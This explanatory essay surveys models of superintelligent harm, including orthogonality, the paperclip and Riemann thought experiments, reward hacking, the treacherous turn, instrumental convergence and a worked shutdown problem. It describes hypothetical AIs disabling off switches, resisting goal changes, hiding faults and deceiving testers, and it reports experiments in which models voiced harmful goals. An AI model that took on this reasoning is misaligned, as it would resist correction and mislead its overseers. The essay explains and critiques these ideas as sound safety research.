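# Models of superintelligent harm: instrumental convergence, indifference and hostility

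## What do hostile, indifferent and misaligned mean when said of an AI?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, including planning and strategy. Many researchers fear that such a system could cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction, if it had the wrong goals. The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, traces the worry to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. The present form of the worry dates from about 2008 and rests on a few models: a machine that uses up the world pursuing a trivial goal, the claim that almost any goal makes survival and resources useful, and the contrast between an AI that hates people and one that does not care about them. Novels and films add another model, the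 machine that enslaves its makers.

A *misaligned* AI has goals or behaviour that differ from what its developers intended, in ways people would object to. The term doesn't specify the AI's motive. A *hostile* AI wants harm to come to people, either as an end in itself or out of an attitude such as spite. An *indifferent* AI gives human welfare no weight, for or against, in its ultimate goals. An AI could be hostile without being misaligned if its developers intended it to hate people.

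### Goals and utility

Suppose a family wants to spend less on groceries, and developers build a program to do the weekly shopping and keep the bill low. The program is an *agent*, meaning that it takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* offers a rough test for whether an agent has a goal, which is whether it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If the bill comes out low even when prices jump or the usual shop closes, then a low bill is among the program's goals. The test doesn't require feelings or consciousness, so saying that an AI "wants" or "cares about" something need only mean that it behaves in this way.

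The low bill is the program's *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake. Collecting vouchers is an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues only because vouchers help lower the bill. The program would stop collecting them if they no longer saved money.

Many of the classic arguments assume an *expected utility maximizer*. Utility is a number that scores an outcome by the agent's own lights. In the standard theory, which Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, summarize, the agent takes each option, multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability, and adds up the results:

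EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an option and o runs over its possible outcomes. The agent always picks the option with the highest total, measured on the same scale. Suppose the program's utility is pounds saved. The supermarket saves £10 for certain. The street market saves £40 with probability 0.3, if the stallholders are clearing their stock, and otherwise nothing, so its expected utility is 0.3 × 40 = 12. The program chooses the market. Most families would rather have the certain £10, and Müller and Cannon note that people often do not decide as the theory prescribes.

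Given the same goal of keeping the family's grocery bill low, a modestly skilled program finds discounts. A more skilled one works out that the lowest possible bill is zero and orders nothing. A superintelligent one could talk the family into fasting, or trick the supermarket into giving its stock away. Each is better than the last at keeping the bill low, and further from what the family meant, which was cheap food that they like to eat. This is misalignment without malice. The developers specified only part of what they wanted, and the program pursued that part.

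### The orthogonality thesis

According to the *orthogonality thesis*, a program clever enough to outwit a supermarket would also understand that families need dinner, but this need not change what it wants. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictured intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes, so that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". One of his examples is an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not the richer kind of rationality that some philosophers think would rule out silly goals.

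Bostrom includes the qualifier "more or less" because a very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and an agent that can rewrite itself and strongly wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis concerns logical possibility. It does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, including one that respects people.

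*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes two versions of the thesis. The weak version holds that almost every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment, and the strong version that it is possible in any given environment. The paper's counterexamples apply only to the strong version. In a grocery-shopping version of a kind of case Häggström describes elsewhere, a more powerful AI that can read the shopping program's code threatens to triple the family's bill forever unless the program adopts a new goal. If the program's only goal is to keep bills low, it then has an excellent reason to give up that goal, since keeping it would triple the bill.

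Armstrong defends a narrower claim than Bostrom's because he thinks Bostrom's thesis, "taken literally, is false". The exceptions are goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complex that the agent would need twenty years each time it checked what its goal was. He holds that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. He makes a weaker claim about agents that people could actually build, which is that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on what their goals could be.

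His best argument concerns an *oracle*, a superintelligent AI that does nothing but answer questions accurately. If people could build one, they could connect it to an ordinary AI with any goal G. The ordinary AI would ask the oracle what each available action would lead to and choose the one that served G best. Together, the two would be a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who denies the thesis therefore has to claim that oracles are impossible, which is awkward because every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions.

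*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that Armstrong argues against a needlessly strong claim, that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. The complaint is fair, because a proof that bad goals are possible doesn't show how likely they are. Someone could still hold the weaker view that ordinary ways of building AI tend to produce decent goals. Armstrong himself says that for designers the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

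### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

Müller and Cannon raise a different objection, that the argument for catastrophe relies on two different senses of "intelligence". To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, like a human's but greater. The orthogonality thesis, they argue, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. People have general intelligence, and they reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds. Someone brought up to count sand could come to see it as a waste of a life, and an intellect far beyond ours should be able to do the same.

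Häggström agrees that the program could reflect on its goal, but until it changes that goal, the goal is its only standard for judging a change. Switching from low bills to well-fed families would almost never make the bills lower, so the program keeps its goal. An objective morality that moved every sufficiently intelligent mind to act on it would defeat this argument. For that, Häggström says, there must be objective moral truths (moral realism), a sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them (he calls this moral cognitivism), and knowing them must compel the agent to act on them (moral internalism).

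Philosophers dispute all of this. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of specialists in metaethics. About 65% accepted or leaned toward realism, but only 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism, compared with 45% for externalism. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to be externalists.

Dung then grants the strongest form of internalism and finds that it does not help. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers on duty and yet feel no motivation to do what duty requires. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor is making sincere moral judgements. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that said killing is wrong and then killed everyone would not have been sincere, which Dung calls "not comforting".

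This refutes the idea that intelligence guarantees decency. It is a weaker objection to a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton, which Dung also discusses, that systems may learn to respond to moral features of the world together with other features, so that removing their ability to respond to one kind would impair their ability to respond to the other. Dung answers that an ability is still not a motive. That is true, but Railton's point is about what learning tends to produce, which depends on how people build these systems.

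### How language models come by their goals

Today's leading AI systems are large language models. In the first stage of training, called *pre-training*, a neural network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers receives text and has to predict what comes next. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts. The network finds useful patterns in the text without anyone coding them by hand. Some of these patterns are about characters. For example, if a woman in a story asks a former colleague for a reference, unaware that he is after the same job, the network needs some model of his motives to continue the story well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026)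 uses this example and calls the characters that a language model learns to simulate *personas*.

The second stage, *post-training*, turns the text predictor into an assistant. The model answers requests in the role of a character, the Assistant, and developers reward some answers over others. The reward may be based on people's preferences between answers or, for mathematics and code, on an automatic check. Either way, training changes the same billions of numbers, and developers cannot write a final goal directly into them. They choose the texts and the rewards, then test the resulting model. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that the objectives used in training often capture only part of what developers intend, as in the example of the low grocery bill. Marks and colleagues leave open whether post-training gives a model any goals of its own, beyond those of the character it plays.

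In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) uses this way of building AI to argue that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. He claims that the models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because the people who wrote their training texts mostly kept to ordinary norms. When such a model is asked for a plan, he argues, monstrous steps never come up because they are extremely improbable continuations.

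This is a plausible account of how these models behave by default. But the texts they learn from also contain villains, and a little further training can make a model act like one. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained models to answer simple coding requests with insecure code, and the models began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Heylighen's argument is about which goals are likely, while Bostrom's thesis was about which are possible.

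### Five motives, and what they do not predict

An AI's motives toward people fall into roughly five kinds.

| Motive | What it amounts to | The shopping program |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | It wants harm to come to people | Orders peanuts because the daughter is allergic |
| Indifferent | Human welfare counts for nothing either way | Orders nothing, since an empty basket costs least |
| Caring slightly | Human welfare counts, but very little | Adds a sack of rice, since it barely affects the bill |
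| Caring in a distorted way | It values something close to human welfare | Wants the family to enjoy its meals, and orders only cake |
| Seeking a high score | It wants the grade, whatever the grade was for | Alters the spreadsheet that records the bill |

Armstrong describes a pure case of hostility, an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to thwart another agent's plans, even after that agent is dead. Heylighen retells Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of distorted care, in which an AI tasked with making people happy counts smiling faces, and so fills the universe with tiny artificial ones. Score-seeking already happens. Dung mentions video-game systems that move in circles forever because that collects points. This is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score from the grading process without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Distorted care and score-seeking, the last two rows of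 the table, can look alike from outside, but an AI that valued smiles would want the faces to exist, while a score-seeker would be satisfied if the counter falsely registered them.

People argue most about the case where an AI cares slightly about humans. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the answer to the question *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* is "Not in the way that matters", on the grounds that most slightly human-like preferences do not give people a slightly nice future. A commenter on the post *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks instead that sparing humanity would require so little of an advanced AI that even a tiny preference for or against people could decide the outcome.

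None of these motives determines how an AI will behave. Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. It might reason that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Häggström concludes that this agent is indifferent to people, since with everything else equal, including the number of games won, the utility of killing everyone is "exactly zero". But everything else is not equal when someone can turn it off. The same applies to the shopping program when a father is about to cancel its bank card, and to him the fight that followed would look just like hatred.

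A hostile AI would keep trying to harm people after it had defeated them. An indifferent AI would have no further reason to oppose them, although it may still take the resources they need to live. Good conduct is not a reliable guide to motive, since a hostile AI that was too weak to win could behave impeccably for years.

### Four kinds of evidence

This debate draws on thought experiments, theorems, stories and experiments, which support very different conclusions. A thought experiment can show that a combination of traits is conceivable and what would follow from it. Bostrom's sand-counter does this for high intelligence with a pointless goal, but it doesn't show whether anyone will ever build such a system. A theorem is certain to hold for every system that meets its assumptions, but it establishes nothing about others. A theorem about expected utility maximizers applies to the shopping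 program only if the program ranks everything on one fixed scale. A story is not evidence of what an AI would do, because its author chose the machine's motives to suit the plot.

An experiment shows what a particular model did in a particular set-up, and the *International AI Safety Report* cautions that such behaviour may not carry over to real use. The result also needs interpreting. Marks and colleagues report a test in which Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, had to continue a train of thought that began with a resolve not to reveal its secret goal. The model named the goal as making paperclips, as in the field's best-known thought experiment. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's post-training encouraged such a goal, and think it likely that the model drew on the AI characters in its training text.

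## What do the paperclip maximizer and similar thought experiments show?

The paperclips that Claude Opus 4 named as its secret goal come from a 2003 thought experiment. In a similar, older one, an AI has the job of proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. It finds the available computers too slow, so it takes over the Earth's resources to build more.

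A leading textbook credits this story to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, though the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that it "possibly originates" with him. Minsky certainly had the worry behind it. In his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) compared giving a computer a goal and letting it choose the method to the tale of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. The more methods people leave open, the more chances a machine has to misinterpret their goals. He thought that once machines could improve themselves, "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for them to put their goals ahead of ours.

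Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, tells the Riemann story on a larger scale. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into *computronium*, material rearranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and everyone dies. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could come to build such a machine. He worried more about developers making the proof the AI's only final goal than about an AI that simply failed to foresee the deaths. The developers want the proof as an instrumental goal, so that mathematicians can read it, and they don't want it badly enough to kill six billion people, but an AI given only the goal would have none of this background. He thought a failure of foresight was less of a worry because an AI clever enough to rebuild the solar system would notice the deaths, and its developers would already have seen smaller blunders of the same kind in the laboratory.

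The disaster therefore comes from the AI having a single goal. The goal is bounded, since the AI could stop once it had a proof. But it can't know in advance how much computing it will need, and because it places no value on people, it would sacrifice them for even a slightly better chance of finding the proof. If it also cared enough about leaving other people's property alone, it would use only the computers it had.

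### A goal with no end

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) used an AI whose goal is to make paperclips rather than find a proof. (Yudkowsky mentioned a paperclip maximizer on a mailing list in March of the same year.) A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, leaving it with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it resists "with all its might" any attempt to change its goal. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the AI in charge of a factory and made maximum output its final goal. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the book, lists the case under "infrastructure profusion", where an AI puts most of the world's resources into the means to its goal.

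The paperclip maximizer's goal is unbounded. The ten-trillionth paperclip is worth as much to the AI as the first, so the AI always has a use for more iron, including iron from other planets.

The story also depends on the AI having no rivals, because a small error in its goal becomes a catastrophe only if it has a decisive advantage over everyone else. Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence could quite possibly block any attempt to stop it, and that it might emerge from a roughly human-level AI within days. A paperclip maximizer would have every reason to run the factory well if its staff could easily switch it off. The IEET, a technology-ethics institute, notes in its account of the 2014 book that Bostrom expects many AI failures to be benign.

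Bostrom points out in the same paper that this resistance to any change of goal can also be reassuring, because a superintelligence that started out friendly would stay friendly, just as the shopping program would keep its goal of low bills. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on the goal the superintelligence starts with.

### Coffee and cancer

Even a modest goal can cause trouble. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even though nobody gave it a wish to live. If the robot expects a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, disabling the switch would raise its chance of success from 95% to 100%. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee would have no reason to leave the switch working.

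This robot has a single goal and is certain what it is. Russell's remedy is to leave the robot unsure what its owner wants. If the owner then reaches for the off switch, the robot has evidence that continuing would be a mistake, perhaps because there is a toddler on the stairs, so it serves its owner best by letting itself be switched off. The remedy works as long as the robot believes that the owner knows better than it does.

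In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell describes an AI that causes harm by obeying a request literally. Asked to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible, it reads the medical literature, comes up with millions of possible drugs, and gives everyone tumours because the fastest way to find a cure is to test the drugs all at once. The person who asked took it for granted that the point of curing cancer was to keep people well. A superintelligence would know this too but, like the shopping program, need not care. It would also need overwhelming capability, since most people would refuse to take part in the trial.

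### Exactly one million paperclips

An AI asked to make only a few paperclips could still have a use for more resources. In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make just 32. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification.

Suppose an AI's utility is 1 if it has made exactly one million good paperclips and 0 otherwise. It makes them and counts them, but is only 99.9% sure that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted or a sensor may be faulty. If it stops here, its expected utility is 0.999. A second count would let it find and fix most of the remaining mistakes, raising its confidence to 99.99% and its expected utility to 0.9999.

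| Count | Confidence afterwards | Gain from this count | Gain if a count costs 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99.9% | | |
| Second | 99.99% | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| Third | 99.999% | 0.00009 | −0.00041 |
| Fourth | 99.9999% | 0.000009 | −0.000491 |

Each count adds a tenth as much as the one before, and all possible counts together would add no more than 0.001. But an expected utility maximizer picks the best option, however small its advantage. If counting again has no downside and no other option offers more, the AI will keep counting for ever. It will also seek better instruments, guards for the warehouse, and computers to search for kinds of error it hasn't considered. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to an AI whose goals concern only its home planet. Such an AI could still use resources from the rest of the cosmos to plan better and build stronger defences.

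All this assumes that the AI can get its extra resources safely. Suppose it could raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.999% by seizing a data centre, but with a 1% risk that people would fight back and destroy the paperclips. Its chance of success would then be 0.99 × 0.99999, or about 0.990, lower than the 0.999 it gets by stopping. Seizing the data centre improves its odds only if the risk is below roughly one in a thousand. A bounded goal therefore gives a good deal of protection against an AI that might lose a fight, but much less against one that can't.

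### Costs, thresholds and deadlines

**A penalty on effort** is the most direct way to stop the counting. In the last column of the table, each count carries a penalty of 0.0005 utility. The second count is still worth making, but the third is not, so the AI stops after two. Bostrom's footnote allows for this, since its argument applies only if there is "no relevant cost" to the agent. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, thinks discussions of AI risk often leave out this step. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, he writes, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

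How much protection this gives depends on what the AI counts as a cost. If it minds only its electricity bill, it will count draining a town's reservoir to cool its computers as free. Costs can also fall, and Bostrom expects the cost of resources to fall radically as technology matures. If better technology cut the cost of a count to 0.00001, the third count would be worth making after all. Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs for a superintelligence is assuming something about its desires. He is right that technology alone doesn't settle the matter, since an AI that strongly disliked using energy would stop early however cheap energy became. But its developers would have to give it that dislike, which brings back the original difficulty of getting the right desires into an AI.

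**A threshold** lets the AI stop once it is 99.9% sure of success, so it has no reason to count the paperclips a second time. But a threshold doesn't choose among the plans that meet it. If making the paperclips quietly gives a 99.9% chance of success and taking over the factory's suppliers by force gives 99.99%, both plans pass, and the AI might carry out whichever it thinks of first. The threshold may also be too high for gentle methods to meet. If a thief in the neighbourhood lowers the chance of success to 99.8%, the AI has to deal with the thief to get back to 99.9%.

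A deadline or impatience makes slow schemes unattractive to an AI. Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no reason to make itself smarter, develop new technology or repurpose anyone's atoms, because doing so would delay the delivery. This is a convincing example of a superintelligence with a single goal and no interest in conquest. But haste can cause harm. Russell's AI, which was also in a hurry, gave people tumours because that was the quickest way to test its drugs. A milk-delivery AI that cares only about speed would likewise have no reason to avoid hitting pedestrians unless hitting them would slow it down.

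A fixed deadline, by contrast, can leave the AI with spare time. If the milk is due at noon and the AI has it ready at ten, it has two hours to spend guarding the bottle. A mild preference for sooner over later may not restrain an AI much either. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts future resources at a constant rate, and concludes that it would not eventually stop sending out probes to gather more. Viewed from today, the agent would discount the resources used to launch a probe in a hundred million years by the same factor as the benefit.

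### When nobody asked for paperclips

These remedies assume that developers can write down a goal and then improve the wording. *The Value Loading Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a case in which developers instead show an AI examples of happy, smiling people, labelled as highly valuable, and let it learn from them what to value. At first the AI makes people smile, and the method seems to have passed its tests. Once it can build things molecule by molecule, it fills the universe with tiny smiling faces, an outcome Heylighen also described.

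The developers wanted happy people, but the AI learned to want smiles. Happiness and smiles occurred together in every training example, so training could not distinguish the two goals. The difference appeared only when the AI could make smiles without people. This scenario still requires an AI with overwhelming capability and a limitless desire for smiles, but it doesn't require a foolish instruction. In 2001, Yudkowsky had counted on visible blunders in the laboratory as an early warning that an AI foresees too little. An AI with a slightly wrong goal may not make such blunders, because in the laboratory the same actions serve both the wrong goal and the right one. This is why he fears that developers may have to succeed on their first attempt with something smarter than themselves.

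The smile story doesn't show how likely such a result is. The right goal and many wrong ones would all fit the same training examples, and which one an AI learns depends on how the learning works.

### The treacherous turn

The smiling AI does well in its tests without intending to deceive anyone, but an AI that understood its situation could do well in them on purpose. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a future in which self-driving cars have fewer accidents as they become smarter, military robots hit fewer civilians, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a closed environment, where it behaves better as it gets smarter. When they let it out, it starts to remake the world according to its own goals. Bostrom calls this the *treacherous turn*. An AI has reason to cooperate while it is too weak to win a fight with humans, but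 no longer has that reason once it can win.

Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. The AI might not try to survive. If it expected its programmers to replace it with a system that had a similar goal, it might malfunction in a reassuring way, so that they drew the wrong lesson and trusted the next system more. In another of his examples, the AI wants to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it has no hidden plan and does this by giving helpful answers and making money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably.

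The AI must have goals that reach far enough into the future to make waiting worthwhile, and it must be able to plan in secret. It must also expect to become overwhelmingly capable, because otherwise it would gain nothing by waiting.

In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (3)*, Danaher (2014) objects that believing in the treacherous turn has "profound epistemic costs". For example, suppose developers think their AI is equally likely to be friendly or treacherous, and that a friendly AI would pass every test. If a treacherous AI would also pass every test, then passing is not evidence either way, and the developers' estimate stays at 50% however many tests the AI passes. If a treacherous AI instead gives itself away in one test out of ten, it has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of passing twenty in a row, and after twenty passes the developers should put the probability of treachery at about 11%.

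So the argument is strongest when applied to an AI that never makes a mistake in deceiving people, and such an AI would have to learn to deceive flawlessly before anyone caught a clumsy attempt. An AI that gained its abilities gradually would probably be a poor liar before it was a good one. If it went from harmless to brilliant within days, as Bostrom thought possible in 2003, there might be little time to catch it.

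Bostrom opens the book with a fable about preparation. Some sparrows, tired of building nests, decide that an owl could help them with the work and watch the neighbourhood cat. According to SuperSummary's *Plot Summary*, one of them, Scronkfinkle, urges the flock to learn how to tame owls before bringing one home. Pastus, the elder bird, sends the flock out to find an owl egg first. In the ending, which Oxford University Press (2014) printed on its blog, two or three sparrows stay behind to work out how to tame owls. They find this very difficult, especially without an owl to practise on, and fear that the others will return with an egg before they have solved it. The fable ends there, and Bostrom dedicated the book to Scronkfinkle.

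The fable makes a reasonable case for working on control early, but it assumes that AI will be dangerous rather than arguing for it. Everyone knows that owls eat sparrows, whereas people disagree about what an AI will want. The sparrows also had no owl to practise on, a difficulty that has eased for AI researchers since 2014 because they now have plenty of weaker systems to work with. Anyone who takes the treacherous turn seriously, though, will doubt that good behaviour in a weaker system is much evidence of how a superintelligent one would behave.

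### The Riemann hypothesis in 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of work. Alpöge steered the search and Claude developed the arguments. Claude took on more of the work over time and, by Alpöge's own account, had far surpassed him by the end.

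Minsky's machine turned to conquest because it was short of computing power, but existing computers turned out to be enough for the problem in his story. The story also makes a conditional claim, that an AI would seize more computers if it wanted nothing but the proof, lacked the computers to find it and was able to take more. The proof doesn't test this claim, because Claude had enough computers and worked with a mathematician who was directing the search. It does show that a system can solve a problem this difficult without first taking over the world, and that a task isn't dangerous merely because it is hard.

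The checking of the proof can be compared with the million paperclips. Several independent programs verified the proof, and a mathematician at the University of Waterloo then repeated the checks. Each check made a hidden error a little less likely, and someone could always have run another. But Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that within a day of the release, two groups of Lean specialists announced their "full confidence" that the proof was correct. For people, checking takes time away from other things they have to do.

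Yudkowsky thinks the proof matters as a sign of capability. Understanding AI quotes him calling the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He compared the announcement to a private company saying it had produced a million tons of enriched uranium. The same article points out that he could be wrong, because the skill may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding. A model that solves the hardest problems in those fields might still struggle to plan a wedding. Seizing the world's computers would be more like planning a wedding, because so much of it depends on what other people do.

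## Why would agents with different goals want the same things?

The machines in both stories seize the Earth's resources, although one wants to prove the Riemann hypothesis and the other wants to make paperclips. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that we should expect this, because resources help with almost any goal. Bostrom restated the idea in 2012 as the *instrumental convergence thesis*, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals.

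Philosophers had made similar arguments before, usually for more optimistic conclusions. Sharadin (2024) gives several examples in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. John Rawls thought that people with different ideas of a good life would all want certain "primary goods", and used this to argue for his principles of justice. Kant, on one common reading, argued that everyone sometimes needs help, so everyone has a reason to want a world in which people help each other.

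Bostrom meant the thesis to help predict what a superintelligence would do. If developers could reliably give an AI a goal, they could predict that it would pursue that goal. If they made the AI by copying a human brain, they might expect it to inherit the person's motives. Convergent goals make some prediction possible even when nobody knows what the AI wants. These predictions should improve as the AI gets smarter, because a smarter agent is less likely to overlook something useful. But they cover only what the AI would try to get, and it might use methods nobody has thought of.

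### Omohundro's drives

According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Omohundro started from microeconomics rather than speculation about machine psychology. Nobody has to program the drives in, because they follow from acting rationally toward a goal. For example, a system has a reason to preserve itself because it can't make further progress toward its goal if it is destroyed.

*Institutional AI* (2026) lists the drives as self-improvement, rational economic behaviour, keeping one's goals intact, self-protection and acquiring resources. Each would help the shopping program from the first section lower the bill. If it forecast prices better, it would find more savings. It would lose money if it spent £5 on electricity to find a £2 voucher. It won't lower the bill if someone gives it another goal or deletes it. With more computers, it could compare more shops.

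*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) mentions another goal from this literature, preventing *counterfeit utility*, which means making sure a high score reflects real success. If a prankster could alter the spreadsheet that records the bill, a program whose goal was to keep the bill itself low would have a reason to lock the spreadsheet.

Omohundro used "drive" to mean one of the "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge that willpower has to resist. He points out that filing a tax return is useful for almost any plan a person might have, but nobody would say people have a drive to do it. *Instrumental succession* reports similar complaints about Omohundro's use of "want" and "try". Omohundro's definition is more cautious than the word "drive", since it allows for developers to counteract a drive.

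### Three programs and an off switch

Self-preservation is the simplest of the five goals on Bostrom's list. The coffee robot in the previous section had a reason to stay on even though it had no wish to live. Bostrom says the same is true, to some degree and under a fairly wide range of conditions, of agents whose final goals concern the future. An agent that can complete its goal right away doesn't have this reason to stay on, and a program with an identical copy on standby may lose nothing by being switched off.

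The owners of three hypothetical programs are about to shut them down for good. The shopping program wants the family's grocery bill for the year to stay under £4,000. Bostrom's sand-counter wants a complete count of the grains on Boracay. The third program looks after an orchid and wants it to be alive next spring. Each program's utility is 1 if it gets what it wants and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is its chance of success.

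| Program | Accepts shutdown | Avoids shutdown safely | Tries to avoid it, with a 30% chance of managing | Accepts, with 0.6 added for obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping program | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Sand-counter | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Orchid-keeper | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 1.10 |

If avoiding shutdown carries no risk and takes no resources, all three programs prefer it. Their goals are unrelated, but each program can do more for its goal while it is running.

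Now suppose that trying to avoid shutdown is risky. An attempt works only 30% of the time, and if it fails, the owner undoes everything the program has done, leaving it no chance of achieving its goal. The shopping program's expected utility from trying is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, less than the 0.30 it gets by accepting shutdown, so it accepts, and so does the orchid-keeper. The sand-counter still resists, because almost no one else would count the sand if it were shut down. It would accept shutdown only if its chance of escape fell below one in sixty.

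In the last column, the developers have given each program a second final goal, obeying a shutdown order, which is worth 0.6. This competing goal makes all three programs obey, which the risk did not, though the sand-counter obeys only by a narrow margin. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the general point that survival may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them taken together.

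But the added goal also gives the shopping program a reason to provoke a shutdown order, perhaps by making an obviously wrong purchase, because it now gets 0.90 from obeying the order and only 0.80 from running undisturbed. The developers could instead subtract 0.6 for disobeying. The programs would still obey and would no longer have a reason to provoke the order, but each would do better if the order never came, so it would have a reason to hide its faults. Experiments are needed to find out whether real AI systems behave like any of these programs.

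### Intelligence, technology and resources

Bostrom's argument for cognitive enhancement is that better reasoning leads to better decisions, which make success more likely. The same argument applies to information. The shopping program chose the street market over the supermarket for an average saving of £12. If it could first find out whether the stallholders were clearing their stock, it would go to the market when they were (a 30% chance) and save £40, and go to the supermarket when they weren't and save £10. Its average saving would rise to 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = £19, so the information is worth £7.

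Bostrom admits many exceptions. An agent that values information only for its use gains nothing from information that won't change its decisions. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need to be clever itself, and one that never bets loses little by having inconsistent beliefs that a bookmaker could exploit. Thinking also uses resources. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom expects an agent to value intelligence very highly in one special case, where its goals are fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence, with a decisive advantage over everyone else.

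Agents with different goals may all want better technology because it turns the same inputs into more of whatever they value. The main exception is when adopting the technology, including learning to use it, would take more effort or resources than it is worth. Agents can also differ on which technology is better. Mechanized looms made more cloth for less money, but handloom weavers may have had good reason to oppose them because the looms would make their skills obsolete. Even a superintelligence without rivals might choose not to develop some technology. Bostrom compares it to a world government that avoids inventing things that would make rebellion easier.

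Resources are useful for much the same reasons as technology. People often accumulate wealth for status, but Bostrom argues that an AI without that motive would still want more than a modest amount, because with mature technology matter and energy can serve almost any goal. The AI could use them to think faster or make backups. A single probe that could copy itself would be enough to start collecting resources from other star systems.

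This argument is weaker for an agent that has competitors or lacks such technology. Gathering more resources may not be worth the effort, and a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything within reach. Bostrom says that the possibility of other powerful superintelligences complicates the reasoning in ways that "we do not currently fully comprehend". This is a large concession, because several companies could easily build comparable systems at about the same time.

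### Keeping the same goal

The shopping program from the first section would keep its goal of low bills because it judges any change by the goal it already has. Bostrom calls this *goal-content integrity*. He argues that an agent will usually do more for its present goal if its future self shares it. This applies only to final goals, since a sensible agent changes its instrumental goals all the time.

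He thinks that for software this is in a sense more fundamental than survival. The shopping program could let someone delete it if a copy with the same goal kept running. Judged by its current goal, surviving with a new preference for expensive cheese would be much worse. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* makes the stronger claim that an agent that cares only about maximizing its utility function will never choose an action it expects to alter that function.

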